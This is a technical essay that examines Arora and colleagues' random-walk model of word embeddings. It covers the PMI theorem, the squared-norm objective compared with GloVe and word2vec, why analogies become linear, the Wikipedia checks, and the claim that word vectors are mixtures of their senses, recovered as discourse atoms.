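The squared entries of c add up to 1, so each of them averages 1/d. The inner product of c with any fixed vector u is then approximately normal with mean 0 and variance |u|²/d, where |u| is the length of u. (If c itself had a Gaussian distribution, as in a later variant of the model, this step would be exact.) Using the rule for the average of an exponential again, with u = v_w + v_w', and taking logarithms gives

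log p(w, w') = |v_w + v_w'|² / 2d − 2 log Z ± ε

The same calculation for a single word gives

log p(w) = |v_w|² / 2d − log Z ± ε

Subtracting the formulas for the two single words from the formula for the pair gives their PMI. The terms in log Z cancel. Since |v_w + v_w'|² equals |v_w|² + |v_w'|² + 2⟨v_w, v_w'⟩, the squared lengths cancel as well, leaving

PMI(w, w') = ⟨v_w, v_w'⟩ / d ± O(ε)

where O(ε) means an error of the same order as ε. This would explain why a PMI table with billions of entries compresses into a few hundred numbers per word. Unlike Levy and Goldberg's result for skip-gram, it doesn't require vectors with a great many dimensions.

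The theorem concerns adjacent words. For a window of q words, Arora and colleagues add the constant log(q(q − 1)/2), because a pair of words can occupy q(q − 1)/2 pairs of positions in the window. For q = 10, there are 45 pairs of positions and the constant is 3.8. When p(w, w') is defined as a share of all recorded pairs, this factor cancels and no constant is needed.

*Using k-way Co-occurrences for Learning Word Embeddings* (Bollegala, Yoshida and Kawarabayashi, 2017) extended the theorem to any number of words. The log probability that k words occur together is the squared length of the sum of their vectors, divided by 2d, minus k log Z. The error from topic drift grows with k², so the formula is most reliable for small groups.

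### An example, and the size of the errors

Suppose two word vectors each have squared length 4d and the cosine between them is 0.5. Their inner product is 0.5 × 4d = 2d, so their PMI is 2, and the words co-occur e², or about 7.4, times as often as they would by chance. The joint and single-word probabilities give the same PMI. The squared length of the sum is 4d + 4d + 2 × 2d = 12d, so log p(w, w') is 6 − 2 log Z. Each word has log p(w) = 2 − log Z. Subtracting both single-word terms from the joint term cancels log Z and leaves 6 − 2 − 2 = 2.

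Halving both vectors without changing their directions leaves the cosine at 0.5 but reduces the squared lengths to d and the PMI to 0.5, so the words occur together only about 1.6 times as often as chance predicts. Each word also becomes rarer by a factor of e^1.5, about 4.5. In this model, a vector's length therefore affects both how common the word is and how far its co-occurrence with other words departs from chance. Ma summarises the theorem by saying that the norm determines frequency and the orientation determines "meaning". That is fair for the single-word formula, but PMI depends on both norm and orientation.

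The error ε has three parts. One is the scatter of Z_c, of order 1/√n. Another, of order 1/d, comes from treating a point on a sphere as if it were Gaussian. The last is of order ε₂ and comes from pretending that neighbouring words share exactly the same c. (The first two orders leave out logarithmic factors.)

All three parts affect PMI most, because the quantity of interest is much smaller there. For two unrelated words with s = 1 in 300 dimensions, |v_w + v_w'|²/2d is about 1, while ⟨v_w, v_w'⟩/d is typically around 1/√300, or 0.06. An error of 0.05 is 5% of the first quantity but nearly as large as the second. PMI also combines three logarithms, each with its own error. Arora and colleagues concede that the noise in PMI could be as large as the signal.

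### The training objective

The formula for pairs can be used to train word vectors. Let X be the number of times a pair occurs in the corpus, and let Δ be the logarithm of the ratio of the pair's expected count under the model to X. If the topic wanders quickly enough, one can treat the recorded pairs as independent draws. The log-likelihood of the corpus is then a constant plus the sum of XΔ over all pairs.

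The expected counts have to add up to the same total as the observed ones, so the sum of X·exp(Δ) equals the sum of X. For small Δ, exp(Δ) is approximately 1 + Δ + Δ²/2, and it follows that the sum of XΔ is about −½ times the sum of XΔ². Making the corpus as likely as possible therefore means making the sum of XΔ² as small as possible. (*Notes on RAND-WALK*, a reader's commentary on the paper, goes through the algebra.) Inserting the formula for log p(w, w') gives the squared-norm objective:

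minimise the sum over pairs of X · (log X − |v_w + v_w'|² − C)²

C is a single constant for the whole corpus. The fitted vectors absorb the factor 1/2d, so they are shorter than the model's vectors by a factor of √(2d).

The weight X reflects how accurate each count is. A count of 10,000 is accurate to about 1%, and a count of 4 only to about 50%, so a method for fitting the true probabilities should give the larger count much more weight. The approximation for small Δ breaks down for rare pairs, but these make up only a small share of the total weight. In practice, Arora and colleagues stop the weight from growing once X reaches about 100, because this improves the results. They suspect that common words like *the* don't fit the model.

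GloVe minimises a very similar objective. Expanding |v_w + v_w'|² gives twice the inner product of the two vectors plus their squared lengths. Rescaling the vectors removes the factor of 2, and the squared lengths take the place of GloVe's free constants for the two words. The weights are also similar, though GloVe's grow only as the ¾ power of the count. Pennington and colleagues chose these features largely by trial and error, whereas here they follow from the model.

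The small difference between the two objectives affects what a vector's length can mean. GloVe can put a word's frequency into the free constant, so the vector's length can reflect other things. The squared-norm objective has no such constant, so common words must have long vectors. A relationship between length and frequency found in one kind of embedding therefore need not hold in the other.

The connection with word2vec is looser. CBOW gives a word w a probability proportional to exp(⟨v_w, a⟩), where a is the average of the neighbours' vectors. The random-walk model provides a reason for averaging. Suppose we see k words with vectors v_1, …, v_k and want to guess the topic behind them. All topics are equally likely beforehand and Z_c is constant, so the probability of a topic c given the words is proportional to exp(⟨v_1 + … + v_k, c⟩). The most probable topic is the unit vector in the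 direction of the sum, which is also the direction of the average.

This justifies the direction of a, but not its length. The best guess for c always has length 1, whereas CBOW uses the average without rescaling it. The average is longer when the neighbours' vectors point in similar directions, which makes CBOW's predicted probabilities more concentrated. Word2vec's second set of vectors also has no counterpart in the model. The derivation is better evidence that CBOW's formula is reasonable than that CBOW is fitting this model.

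### Why relations become lines

None of this explains why *king* minus *queen* resembles *man* minus *woman*. An explanation would be fairly easy if inner products equalled PMI exactly, but the match is far from exact. When Arora and colleagues trained vectors to fit PMI directly, the average error was 17%. The squared distance that an analogy solver minimises, |v_a − v_b − v_c + v_d|², contains six inner products, each with its own error. According to *word embeddings 2*, the best and second-best answers typically differ by only 10–15%. The errors ought to obscure the right answer, yet the method works most of the time.

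The explanation starts with an assumption about ratios that Pennington and colleagues had also used. Take any word χ and compare how often it appears near *king* and near *queen*. For *walks* or *food* the ratio is close to 1. For *Henry* it is well above 1, and for *Elizabeth* or *dress* it is well below. The ratios for *man* and *woman* should follow roughly the same pattern. In general, for any pair (a, b) in a relation R,

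p(χ | a) / p(χ | b) = ν_R(χ) · noise

where ν_R(χ) depends on the relation and on χ, but not on the pair. The noise may be large.

Taking logarithms turns the left side into PMI(χ, a) − PMI(χ, b). By the theorem, this is ⟨v_χ, v_a − v_b⟩/d plus some error. So each word χ in the vocabulary provides one equation:

⟨v_χ, v_a − v_b⟩ = d · log ν_R(χ) + noise

With a vocabulary of 68,430 words and vectors of 300 dimensions, there are 68,430 noisy equations for the 300 unknown entries of v_a − v_b. This is an ordinary regression problem, and most of the noise averages out because there are far more equations than unknowns.

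Geometrically, the noise is a vector with n entries, one for each word. The equations can reproduce only vectors in a d-dimensional part of that n-dimensional space. If the noise points in a random direction, only about √(d/n) of its length falls within that part, and the regression discards the rest. The pattern log ν_R survives to the extent that word vectors can express it at all. Arora and colleagues prove that the noise, relative to the signal, shrinks by a factor of √(d/n), apart from constants. For d = 300 and n = 68,430 this is 0.066, a fifteenfold reduction. What is left is

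v_a − v_b = μ_R + small noise

with the same vector μ_R for every pair in the relation.

The theorem requires three conditions. First, the word vectors must spread reasonably widely in every direction. If they were almost flat in one direction, the regression would have little information about it and would magnify the noise there. Second, no word vector can be much longer than √d. Third, the noise must behave as if it were random with respect to the word vectors, which is the hardest condition to justify. For example, *queen* is also a chess piece, a rock band and a kind of bee, and these uses distort the ratios for *bishop*, *guitar* and *hive*, and for whole groups of words with similar vectors. Word vectors can express such distortions very well, so the regression keeps them.

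The measured difference vectors suggest that this does happen. Their average cosine with the shared direction was 0.51, so the remainder is about 1.7 times as long as the shared part. If the remainder were random noise left after a fifteenfold reduction, the noise in the original ratios would have been about 25 times as large as the pattern. This is possible, because most words have nothing to do with gender and contribute only noise, but it seems more likely that much of the remainder is not random.

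The derivation also proves more than the label "relations = lines" suggests, because every pair should differ by the same vector μ_R, in length as well as direction. The length comes from the ratio assumption. If the ratios for *king* and *queen* were the squares of those for *man* and *woman*, their logarithms would be twice as large, v_king − v_queen would be 2μ_R, and the two pairs would share only a direction. *word embeddings 2* states the observed regularity in this weaker form, with a multiplier that differs from pair to pair. The evidence offered for the theory therefore concerns only the direction of a concept, although the theory also predicts its magnitude.

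The noise argument does help explain why word vectors of a few hundred dimensions solve analogies better than longer ones. Arora and colleagues reject the common explanation that smaller models generalise better. They argue that the training never involves analogies, so there is no reason to expect a smaller model to be better at them.

*word embeddings 2* also considers the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem that any N points fit into about (log N)/δ² dimensions with their distances distorted by at most a fraction δ. For 100,000 words and a distortion of 10%, that is over 1,000 dimensions, which is too many. The lemma also implies that adding dimensions can only help, but in practice accuracy peaks and then falls. The fall makes sense if low dimension filters out noise, because each added dimension lets in a little more. With too few dimensions, the vectors can't express the pattern.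 The theorem doesn't predict where the peak should be.

### Checks on Wikipedia

Arora and colleagues tested the model on the March 2015 English Wikipedia, which has about 3 billion words. They dropped words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, which left a vocabulary of 68,430, and counted neighbours up to ten words away on each side. They then trained vectors with the squared-norm objective and, for comparison, with GloVe and word2vec.

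**The partition function.** For 1,000 random directions of c, Z_c was mostly within 10% of its mean. Z_c was also concentrated for GloVe and word2vec vectors, especially GloVe and CBOW. How strongly these results support the assumption depends on the length chosen for c, because the terms of the sum differ more when c is longer. The paper sets the length of c so that its product with the average length of the word vectors is 4.

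This test is easy to pass. In 300 dimensions, the inner products are then typically about 4/√300, or 0.23, in size, so most terms lie between 0.8 and 1.3, and a sum of 68,430 of them would vary by only about 0.1% if the vectors pointed in random directions. The observed variation is far larger, which could be because the word vectors share a common component. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) reports that word vectors have a mean vector whose length is up to half the average length of a word vector, which at this scale would make Z_c vary by about 12%.

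Z_c would be less steady at the vector lengths that the fit implies. The singular values of the fitted vectors give an average squared length of about 5. The training objective equates this with |v_w|²/2d, so in the model's units the inner products should typically have a magnitude of about √(2 × 5), or 3.2. At that scale, the standard deviation of Z_c would be around 60% of its mean even if the directions were perfectly random. The paper's check therefore shows that Z_c is steady when the vectors are short, but the model needs long vectors to account for the range of word frequencies.

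Khalife, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) prove in *Further results on latent discourse models and word embeddings* that Z_c is also nearly constant for vectors distributed uniformly in a cube centred on the origin, so a nearly constant Z_c is not evidence for the Gaussian assumption in particular. Bollegala and colleagues repeated the check on a larger, 4.6-billion-word Wikipedia corpus and found Z_c concentrated around its mean. But they rescaled every histogram to the same variance, which hides how wide the original spread was.

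**Singular values.** The noise-reduction theorem requires the word vectors to spread in every direction. The singular values of the table of word vectors measure this spread along d perpendicular directions. Ideally, for a theory based on randomness, the smallest singular value would be close to their quadratic mean (the square root of the average square). For the squared-norm vectors, the quadratic mean was 34.3 and the smallest value was 11, a ratio of 3.1. The ratio was 1.4 for GloVe, 3.1 for skip-gram and 10.1 for CBOW.

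Arora and colleagues describe all of these as small constants, which is enough for a theorem that ignores constants. But a random table of this size would have a ratio of about 1.07. With a ratio of 10, the regression magnifies noise tenfold in the weakest direction, which cancels most of the fifteenfold reduction. CBOW nevertheless had the highest total accuracy on the Google analogy questions, and GloVe, whose vectors are much more evenly spread, did slightly worse. Either the weak directions don't matter for analogies, or something besides noise reduction contributes to the accuracy.

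**Fit to the counts.** The squared-norm vectors fit the log counts with an average error of 5%, compared with 17% for vectors trained on PMI. The theory predicts this ordering, but percentages exaggerate the difference because log counts are larger numbers than PMIs. An error of 5% is also not especially small on a logarithmic scale. If a pair occurs 1,000 times, its log count is 6.9, and a 5% error in the log count puts the predicted count off by a factor of 1.4.

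Both averages give more weight to frequent pairs. Khalife and colleagues ran ordinary regressions, in which a rare pair counts as much as a common one, and got a much worse result for PMI. They trained squared-norm vectors on part of Wikipedia, about 267 million words, and compared the PMI of each pair with its inner product. In 300 dimensions the correlation was 0.24 for adjacent words and 0.15 for a window of ten. In 50 dimensions the correlations were 0.04 and 0.09. Pairs of a word with itself, which tend to have high PMIs, appear to produce much of the increase with dimension. The formula for log p(w, w') fit far better, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.80. For GloVe vectors the correlation with PMI was at most 0.10, but GloVe isn't designed to fit PMI with a single vector per word, so this is weaker evidence against the theorem.

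They also prove that a perfect fit is impossible. A table of inner products among one set of vectors has to be positive semidefinite, so none of its diagonal entries can be negative. In the theorem, the diagonal entry for a word is its PMI with itself, |v_w|²/d, so every word should occur next to itself at least as often as chance predicts. But *the* almost never occurs next to itself. Khalife and colleagues conclude that either real language doesn't follow the model or current training methods don't find the vectors it describes. For words like *the*, it seems clear that real language doesn't follow the model.

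**Analogies.** Finally, Arora and colleagues compared accuracy on the Google questions and on the grammar questions by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig.

| Questions | Squared-norm vectors | GloVe | CBOW | Skip-gram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, meaning | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Google, grammar | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Mikolov, adjectives | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mikolov, nouns | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
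| Mikolov, verbs | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

On questions of meaning, the squared-norm vectors nearly match GloVe and beat both versions of word2vec, even though the method has almost nothing to tune. They do worse on most of the grammar questions. Arora and colleagues attribute this to word order, which their model ignores and which they think the other methods capture to some extent. After *she*, for example, *thinks* is more likely than *think*. But GloVe was trained on the same counts as the squared-norm vectors, and CBOW averages the surrounding words, so neither has access to word order. Another possible reason is that these methods have extra vectors and constants, so the length of a vector doesn't have to encode frequency.

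## The case that a word vector is a weighted average of its senses

*Tie* can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but an embedding has only one vector for it. Many researchers thought that a single vector couldn't capture several senses, and some built systems that learn a separate vector for each. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that ordinary embeddings already contain the senses, added together:

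v_tie ≈ α₁ v_tie1 + α₂ v_tie2 + α₃ v_tie3 + …

None of the weights is negative, and *tie1*, *tie2* and *tie3* stand for the separately labelled senses, whose vectors are hypothetical.

In the version published in 2018, the weight of a sense is its share of the word's uses. These weights sum to 1, so the word vector is a convex combination of the sense vectors, as the second reading of the hypothesis requires. The first version, from January 2016, had different weights, and the difference is large for rare senses.

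### From contexts to a word vector

The published argument relies on a slightly modified random-walk model. The topic vector c, which always had length 1 in the original, is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, so its length varies and some topic directions can be more common than others. All n words in a window come from the same c, by the same formula as before.

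Since c no longer has a fixed length, the partition function Z_c can't be constant. Arora and colleagues assume that it is about Z · exp(|c|²) for some constant Z. Z_c should grow with the length of c, because a longer c spreads its inner products with the word vectors further apart, and a wider spread makes the sum of their exponentials larger.

Suppose we know that a window contains the word w, and we want to guess c. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the Gaussian density of c by the probability of w given c. In the simplest case, c has the same variance λ in every direction, and the product is proportional to

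exp( ⟨v_w, c⟩ − |c|² − |c|²/2λ )

This is again a Gaussian in c, with mean v_w / (2 + 1/λ). If we know all n words in the window, there are n inner products and n factors of exp(−|c|²), and the mean becomes (v_1 + … + v_n) / (2n + 1/λ).

These two guesses must agree on average. If we take every window that contains w, make the guess from all n words in each, and average the guesses, we should get the guess from w alone. Setting the two equal and solving for v_w gives

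v_w = [ (n + 2nλ) / (1 + 2nλ) ] · u_w

where u_w is the average vector of the words in w's windows.

If the variance differs between directions, each direction has its own multiplier, and the number in square brackets becomes a matrix A. The paper's first theorem is that v_w ≈ A u_w, with the same A for every word. For windows of ten words, the multiplier is 4 in a direction with variance 0.1 and only 1.04 in a direction with variance 10. The matrix therefore gives less weight to the directions of common topics relative to the others. When Arora and colleagues estimated A from real text, the direction it shrank most had *with*, *as* and *the* among its nearest words.

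### A word with two senses

The second theorem takes only a few more lines. Suppose *tie* occurs 1,000 times, 900 times as clothing and 100 times as a drawn match. The average context over all 1,000 uses is 0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the average contexts of the two senses. This is arithmetic and holds for any text. Applying A to both sides gives

v_tie ≈ A(0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂) = 0.9 Au₁ + 0.1 Au₂ ≈ 0.9v₁ + 0.1v₂

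In general, if the senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, then v_w ≈ αv₁ + βv₂ with

α = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂) and β = f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)

All the empirical content is in the first theorem. If the map from contexts to vectors depended on how common a word is, v₁, v₂ and v_tie would each need a different map, and the shares would not carry over. (That is a real worry, because the original model ties the length of a vector to the word's frequency.)

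Any linear map turns a weighted average of sense vectors into a weighted average of the mapped vectors, with the same weights. This makes the result less dependent on which of several equally good embeddings training reaches than many lengths and angles are. Arora and colleagues calculate that, in their model, the GloVe and word2vec objectives lead to vectors that differ from v_w only by a linear map, so the theorem should hold for those vectors too.

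Suppose the clothing sense v₁ and the match sense v₂ are at right angles and both have length 1. Then v_tie = 0.9v₁ + 0.1v₂ has length √(0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.906. Its cosine is 0.9/0.906 ≈ 0.99 with the clothing sense and 0.1/0.906 ≈ 0.11 with the match sense.

Random directions in 300 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a cosine of 0.11 is hardly above chance. About 3% of random directions would have a cosine at least that high. If unrelated words pointed in random directions, some 1,900 words in a vocabulary of 68,430 would be closer to *tie* than its own second sense is. A sense with a tenth of a word's uses would be in the vector, but nobody could find it by looking for nearby directions.

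Another difficulty with the derivation is that the model can't be exactly true of both the labelled and the unlabelled corpus. If *tie1* and *tie2* each follow the formula, then the probability of *tie* in topic c is proportional to exp(⟨c, v₁⟩) + exp(⟨c, v₂⟩), and in general no single vector v makes exp(⟨c, v⟩) equal to this sum for every c.

The mismatch can be large. Suppose that in a text about clothing the two inner products are 3 and 0. The sum of their exponentials is then e³ + 1, or about 21. With equal shares, the averaged vector has an inner product of 1.5, and e^1.5 is about 4.5, so it makes *tie* almost five times too rare in that topic. The plain sum v₁ + v₂ gives e³, about 20, which is much closer. No single vector can match the sum of exponentials in every topic, so training has to compromise, and it isn't obvious from the theory that the compromise is the average.

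### The weights in the first version

The January 2016 version began with an experiment in which Arora and colleagues picked two random words, replaced every occurrence of either with one artificial word, and trained a vector for it while keeping all other word vectors fixed. They did this for 100 artificial words, with the more common original word up to about 100 times as frequent as the other. Each new vector lay close to the plane through the two original vectors, and the cosine of its angle with the plane averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

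Its position in the plane didn't match the shares, though. The commoner word had a weight of about 1 whatever the frequency ratio was. The weight of the rarer word fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the ratio, with a correlation of −0.67. A rough fit is

β ≈ 1 − 0.5 log₁₀(ratio)

so each tenfold increase in the ratio costs the rarer word about half a unit of weight. The correlation leaves more than half of the variation in β unexplained, which Arora and colleagues put down partly to properties of the individual words.

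Their explanation starts from PMI. Merging two words doesn't change how often *goalless* occurs next to the rarer one, but the merged word has a higher total count. If the match sense makes up a tenth of the uses of *tie*, the PMI of *goalless* with *tie* is lower than its PMI with the match sense alone by log 10, or 2.3. For *trousers* and the clothing sense, the reduction is only log(10/9), or 0.1. If both PMIs were originally 5, they fall to 2.7 for *goalless* and 4.9 for *trousers*. The PMI of *goalless* is still more than half its original value, although the match sense accounts for only a tenth of the uses.

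The logarithm is responsible for this. Dividing a probability by ten subtracts a constant from its logarithm, whereas averaging contexts would divide the contribution itself by ten. Since the inner products of the new vector have to fit the reduced PMIs, the vector keeps about half of v₂. Arora and colleagues derive the weights

1 − c₁ log(1 + r) for the commoner word and 1 − c₂ log(1 + 1/r) for the rarer one

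where r is the rarer word's frequency divided by the commoner word's, and c₁ and c₂ are constants, each roughly one divided by a typical PMI of the word's neighbours.

The derivation assumes that the original vectors fit PMI exactly, that v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, and that no word occurs near both of the original words. The last assumption is reasonable for words like *trousers* and *goalless*, but false for *the*, which occurs near both.

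The table compares the two sets of weights for senses of equal length at right angles, using the rough fit for the first version.

| Commoner sense is how many times as frequent | Weights by share (2018) | Cosine with rarer sense | Weights in the first version (2016) | Cosine with rarer sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 and 1 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 and 0.52 | 0.46 |
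| 50 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 and 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

When one sense is nine times as common as the other, a cosine of 0.46 is eight standard deviations from zero, so the rare sense would be easy to find. The conclusion of the paper's first version calls the logarithm key to the success of the whole method, because it gives rarer senses more than their proportional weight. The paper argues that the rarer sense is likely to keep a positive and non-trivial weight even at a ratio of 100, because the logarithm of 100 is less than 5, but the rough fit gives it a weight of zero at that ratio.

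The first version's weights also don't describe an average, because they sum to more than 1. The sum is 1.52 when one sense is nine times as frequent as the other, and 2 when they are equally frequent, which makes the word vector twice as long as the average of its senses. With these weights, *tie* lies in the wedge between its senses but well beyond the line that joins them. Lengths would still matter, since the vector would be the whole of the main sense plus part of the other, but the claim that a word vector is a convex combination of its senses would be false.

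### How well the map works

To test the first theorem, Arora and colleagues took up to a million paragraphs of Wikipedia and averaged the vectors of the words in a 20-word window around each occurrence of a word. They used a weighted average called a SIF embedding, which counts frequent words less and comes from a version of the model in which words sometimes appear regardless of the topic. They averaged the results over all of the word's occurrences to get u_w. They then fitted the matrix A by least squares on two thirds of the words and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining third.

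The cosine between predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.94 with 250,000 paragraphs and 0.96 with a million. Without A, the cosine between u_w and v_w was only about 0.58. The original random-walk model implies that A leaves every vector unchanged, so the 0.58 is evidence against that model and the reason the paper needed the Gaussian version.

These cosines are very high for words that were not used in the fit. This may be partly because, as the paper describes it, the window includes the word itself, so v_w contributes to its own average. Even if the other words in the windows averaged to the same vector for every word, a linear map could recover most of v_w from that contribution alone. A cleaner test would leave each word out of its own windows.

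The map A also helps with an older method, which finds a word's senses by clustering its contexts. Arora and colleagues clustered 1,000 windows around *access*. The words nearest to one cluster's centre were *and*, *a*, *to* and *the*. After they applied A to that centre, the nearest words were *access*, *accessible*, *allowing* and *provide*.

### How well the average works

The published version tests the second theorem by repeating the experiment with artificial words, or pseudowords, on a larger scale. Arora and colleagues merged each of m random pairs of words into a pseudoword, trained vectors for the pseudowords, and compared each vector with the average that the theorem predicts. The relative error is the squared distance between the two vectors, divided by the squared length of the prediction. SN stands for vectors trained with the squared-norm objective.

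| Merged pairs | Cosine, GloVe | Relative error, GloVe | Cosine, SN | Relative error, SN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With 30,000 pairs, pseudowords make up about 90% of the vocabulary. Almost every word then has pseudowords for neighbours, and the old vectors are no longer a good guide to what the senses should look like, so a drop is unsurprising. The drop for SN vectors at 1,000 pairs is harder to explain, because the 2,000 merged words are only about 3% of the vocabulary and the GloVe results hardly change. In a further test, word2vec vectors were trained from scratch on the merged corpus and aligned with the old ones, giving cosines between 0.86 and 0.92.

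Arora and colleagues take these results as support for the theorem. The results are good evidence that the vectors of merged words are close to some mixture of the originals, but weak evidence that the weights equal each word's share of the occurrences. If the two sense vectors are equally long and at right angles, the cosine between the 2018 prediction and the rough fit from 2016 never falls below about 0.93, whatever the frequency ratio. A pseudoword that matched the 2016 formula exactly would therefore seem to confirm the 2018 one. At a frequency ratio of nine to one, even a vector with no contribution from the rarer word would have a cosine of 0.99 with the 2018 prediction.

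Unlike cosines, relative errors depend on vector length. For GloVe with ten pairs, the average cosine of 0.91 would give a relative error of 0.18 if the trained and predicted vectors had equal length. The reported error is 0.29, so their lengths must differ. If the averages described a single typical pair, the trained vector would be either about 25% longer than predicted or about 43% shorter. The figures for SN vectors give nearly the same two results.

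The 2016 weights imply that the trained vector should be longer than the weighted average, by 25% at a frequency ratio of nine to one and by 100% at equal frequency. Reporting the vectors' lengths, or fitting α and β for each pseudoword as the first version did, would be an easy way to check this. The published experiment doesn't show whether the word vector is on the line between its sense vectors, and the earlier experiment suggests that it isn't.

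Merging random words is also artificial because the senses of real words are often related. The ideal test would be to label the senses of many real words throughout a corpus, but that takes a lot of work. Arora and colleagues instead used WordNet, a hand-built database that lists each word's senses with definitions and example sentences. They turned the text for each sense into a vector by averaging its word vectors and applying A. They then measured the angle between the word's own vector and the span of its sense vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The words came from a task on finding word senses at SemEval 2010, a competition for language software.

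The average cosine was 0.72 for GloVe, 0.73 for skip-gram and 0.76 for SN vectors. These values are far above chance, since a random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the span of three others. But between 42% and 48% of the vector's squared length is outside the span, perhaps because a paragraph of dictionary text gives only a rough estimate of a sense.

But the test allows weights of any size and sign, so a good result doesn't show that the word vector is an average rather than some other linear combination. The test may also make the theory look better supported than it is, since a dictionary's example sentence usually contains the word it illustrates. Unless one removes the word first, its vector contributes to each of its sense vectors. A useful comparison would have been the span of sense vectors built from the same sentences without the word.

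### Finding the senses with discourse atoms

Knowing that v_tie is a mixture doesn't reveal what it is a mixture of, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to v_tie. Arora and colleagues get round this by decomposing all the words at once. The clothing sense of *tie* should resemble *shoe* and *jacket*, so one vector for clothing might serve all three words. They look for m vectors A₁, …, A_m of length 1 such that every word vector is approximately a sum of a few of them:

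v_w = α_w1 A₁ + α_w2 A₂ + … + α_wm A_m + error

At most k of the weights for each word may differ from zero. This is sparse coding, a technique that neuroscientists and engineers had already used on images. The program starts with randomly chosen word vectors as its A_j, then alternates between finding the best few A_j for each word and adjusting the A_j to reduce the total squared error. If k were 1, the procedure would amount to sorting the words into clusters, and a larger k allows those clusters to overlap.

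Arora and colleagues call the A_j discourse atoms because, in their model, a vector of length 1 represents a topic. The words nearest to an atom show its topic. One atom is near *orchestra*, *philharmonic* and *conductor*, and another is near *membrane*, *mitochondria* and *cytosol*.

The best settings were k = 5 and about 2,000 atoms. With k above 5, some weights are too small to distinguish from noise. Arora and colleagues arrived at the number of atoms by running the program several times. They report that about two thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate in the others, with an inner product above 0.85. They merged the runs and discarded atoms without a clear meaning, including some that corresponded to the user names of Wikipedia editors or the surnames of people called Albert. This left 2,095 atoms.

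The table shows the atoms for *tie* and *spring*. The last column is an interpretation, since the program only supplies vectors.

| Word | Nearest words to the atom | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *tie* | trousers, blouse, waistcoat | clothing |
| *tie* | season, teams, winning | sport in general |
| *tie* | scoreline, goalless, equaliser | drawn match |
| *tie* | wires, cables, wiring | fastening, or an error |
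| *tie* | operatic, soprano, mezzo | error |
| *spring* | beginning, until, months | part of the year |
| *spring* | dampers, brakes, suspension | metal coil |
| *spring* | flower, flowers, flowering | season of growth |
| *spring* | creek, brook, river | source of water |
| *spring* | humid, winters, warm | climate, or an error |

Most of these are recognisable, but atoms and senses don't match one to one. The drawn-match and season senses each have two atoms. The program assigns each word up to five atoms, however many senses it has, and Arora and colleagues say the last one or two are often mistakes. For *bank*, the first version lists an atom near *hsbc* and *citibank* and another near *river* and *tributaries*. The other three are near *believe* and *why*, *masjid* and *bazar*, and *occult* and *freemasonry*.

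A second round of sparse coding expressed each atom as a combination of at most two vectors for broader topics. The atom for biochemistry was roughly the sum of a vector for chemistry and one for biology.

### Why the atoms don't form an average

Each atom has length 1 by definition and nothing makes the five weights sum to 1, so the weights can't be the shares of five senses. The squared-norm vectors have an average squared length of about 5. A word's atoms are usually nearly at right angles to one another, so if the error is small, the squares of the weights add up to roughly the squared length of the vector. Five non-negative weights whose squares add up to 5 have a sum between about 2.2 and 5.

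Rescaling a word's atoms can always make its positive weights sum to 1, so it isn't evidence that word vectors are averages. For *tie*, this means multiplying the length of each atom by the sum of the word's weights. *Jacket* shares an atom with *tie* but would probably need a different length for it, so each word would have to be rescaled separately.

The weights are almost always positive, although the program allows negative ones. Reversing the sign of an atom and all its weights changes nothing, so we can always make at least half of an atom's weights positive, but the observed share is well above half. Arora and colleagues suggest that the topics a word appears in explain its use better than the topics it avoids. This is decent evidence that word vectors are non-negative mixtures of topic directions. In terms of the earlier two-dimensional example, the atoms locate the wedge but not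 the line.

If each sense's weight equals its share of the word's uses, a sense with a tenth of the uses contributes about 1% of the vector's squared length in the example above, and a search for the five most important atoms would probably miss it. With the 2016 weights, it contributes about 21%. The method's success with minor senses is therefore easier to explain if the 2016 weights are more accurate, or if the minor senses it finds aren't very rare.

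### The police lineup

To test the atoms overall, Arora and colleagues compiled 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses. Students described each sense with eight related words taken from dictionary definitions and examples. For the tool sense of *axe*, these were *handle*, *harvest*, *cutting*, *split*, *tool*, *wood*, *battle* and *chop*. The test presents a word with 20 senses, some its own and the rest from other words, and the task is to pick out the word's own senses.

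The program collected the atoms for the word and its inflected forms, such as plurals and past tenses. It then found the two best-matching senses for each atom and returned the four best overall. On average, 63% of its choices were correct (the precision), and it found 70% of the true senses (the recall). Four random choices would be right about 18% of the time, since a word has 3.5 senses on average. Among graduate students who took the same test, native English speakers scored between 75% and 90%, and non-native speakers did about as well as the program.

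Other embeddings did worse. When the program returned three senses instead of four, GloVe vectors reduced precision and recall by less than one percentage point each, and CBOW vectors reduced precision by 2.3 points and recall by 4.9. Vectors from NNSE, a 2012 method that factorises the PMI table, reduced both by 23 points.

It is less clear how much the atoms contribute to the score. The program rates a sense by adding two numbers, the similarity of the sense's eight words to the atom and their similarity to the ambiguous word's whole vector. The second number can be calculated without decomposing the vector. *Axe* is presumably closer to *chop* and *wood* than to the words for a random sense of *ring*, so a program that used only the word's own vector might do fairly well. We would need that program's score to judge what the atoms add.

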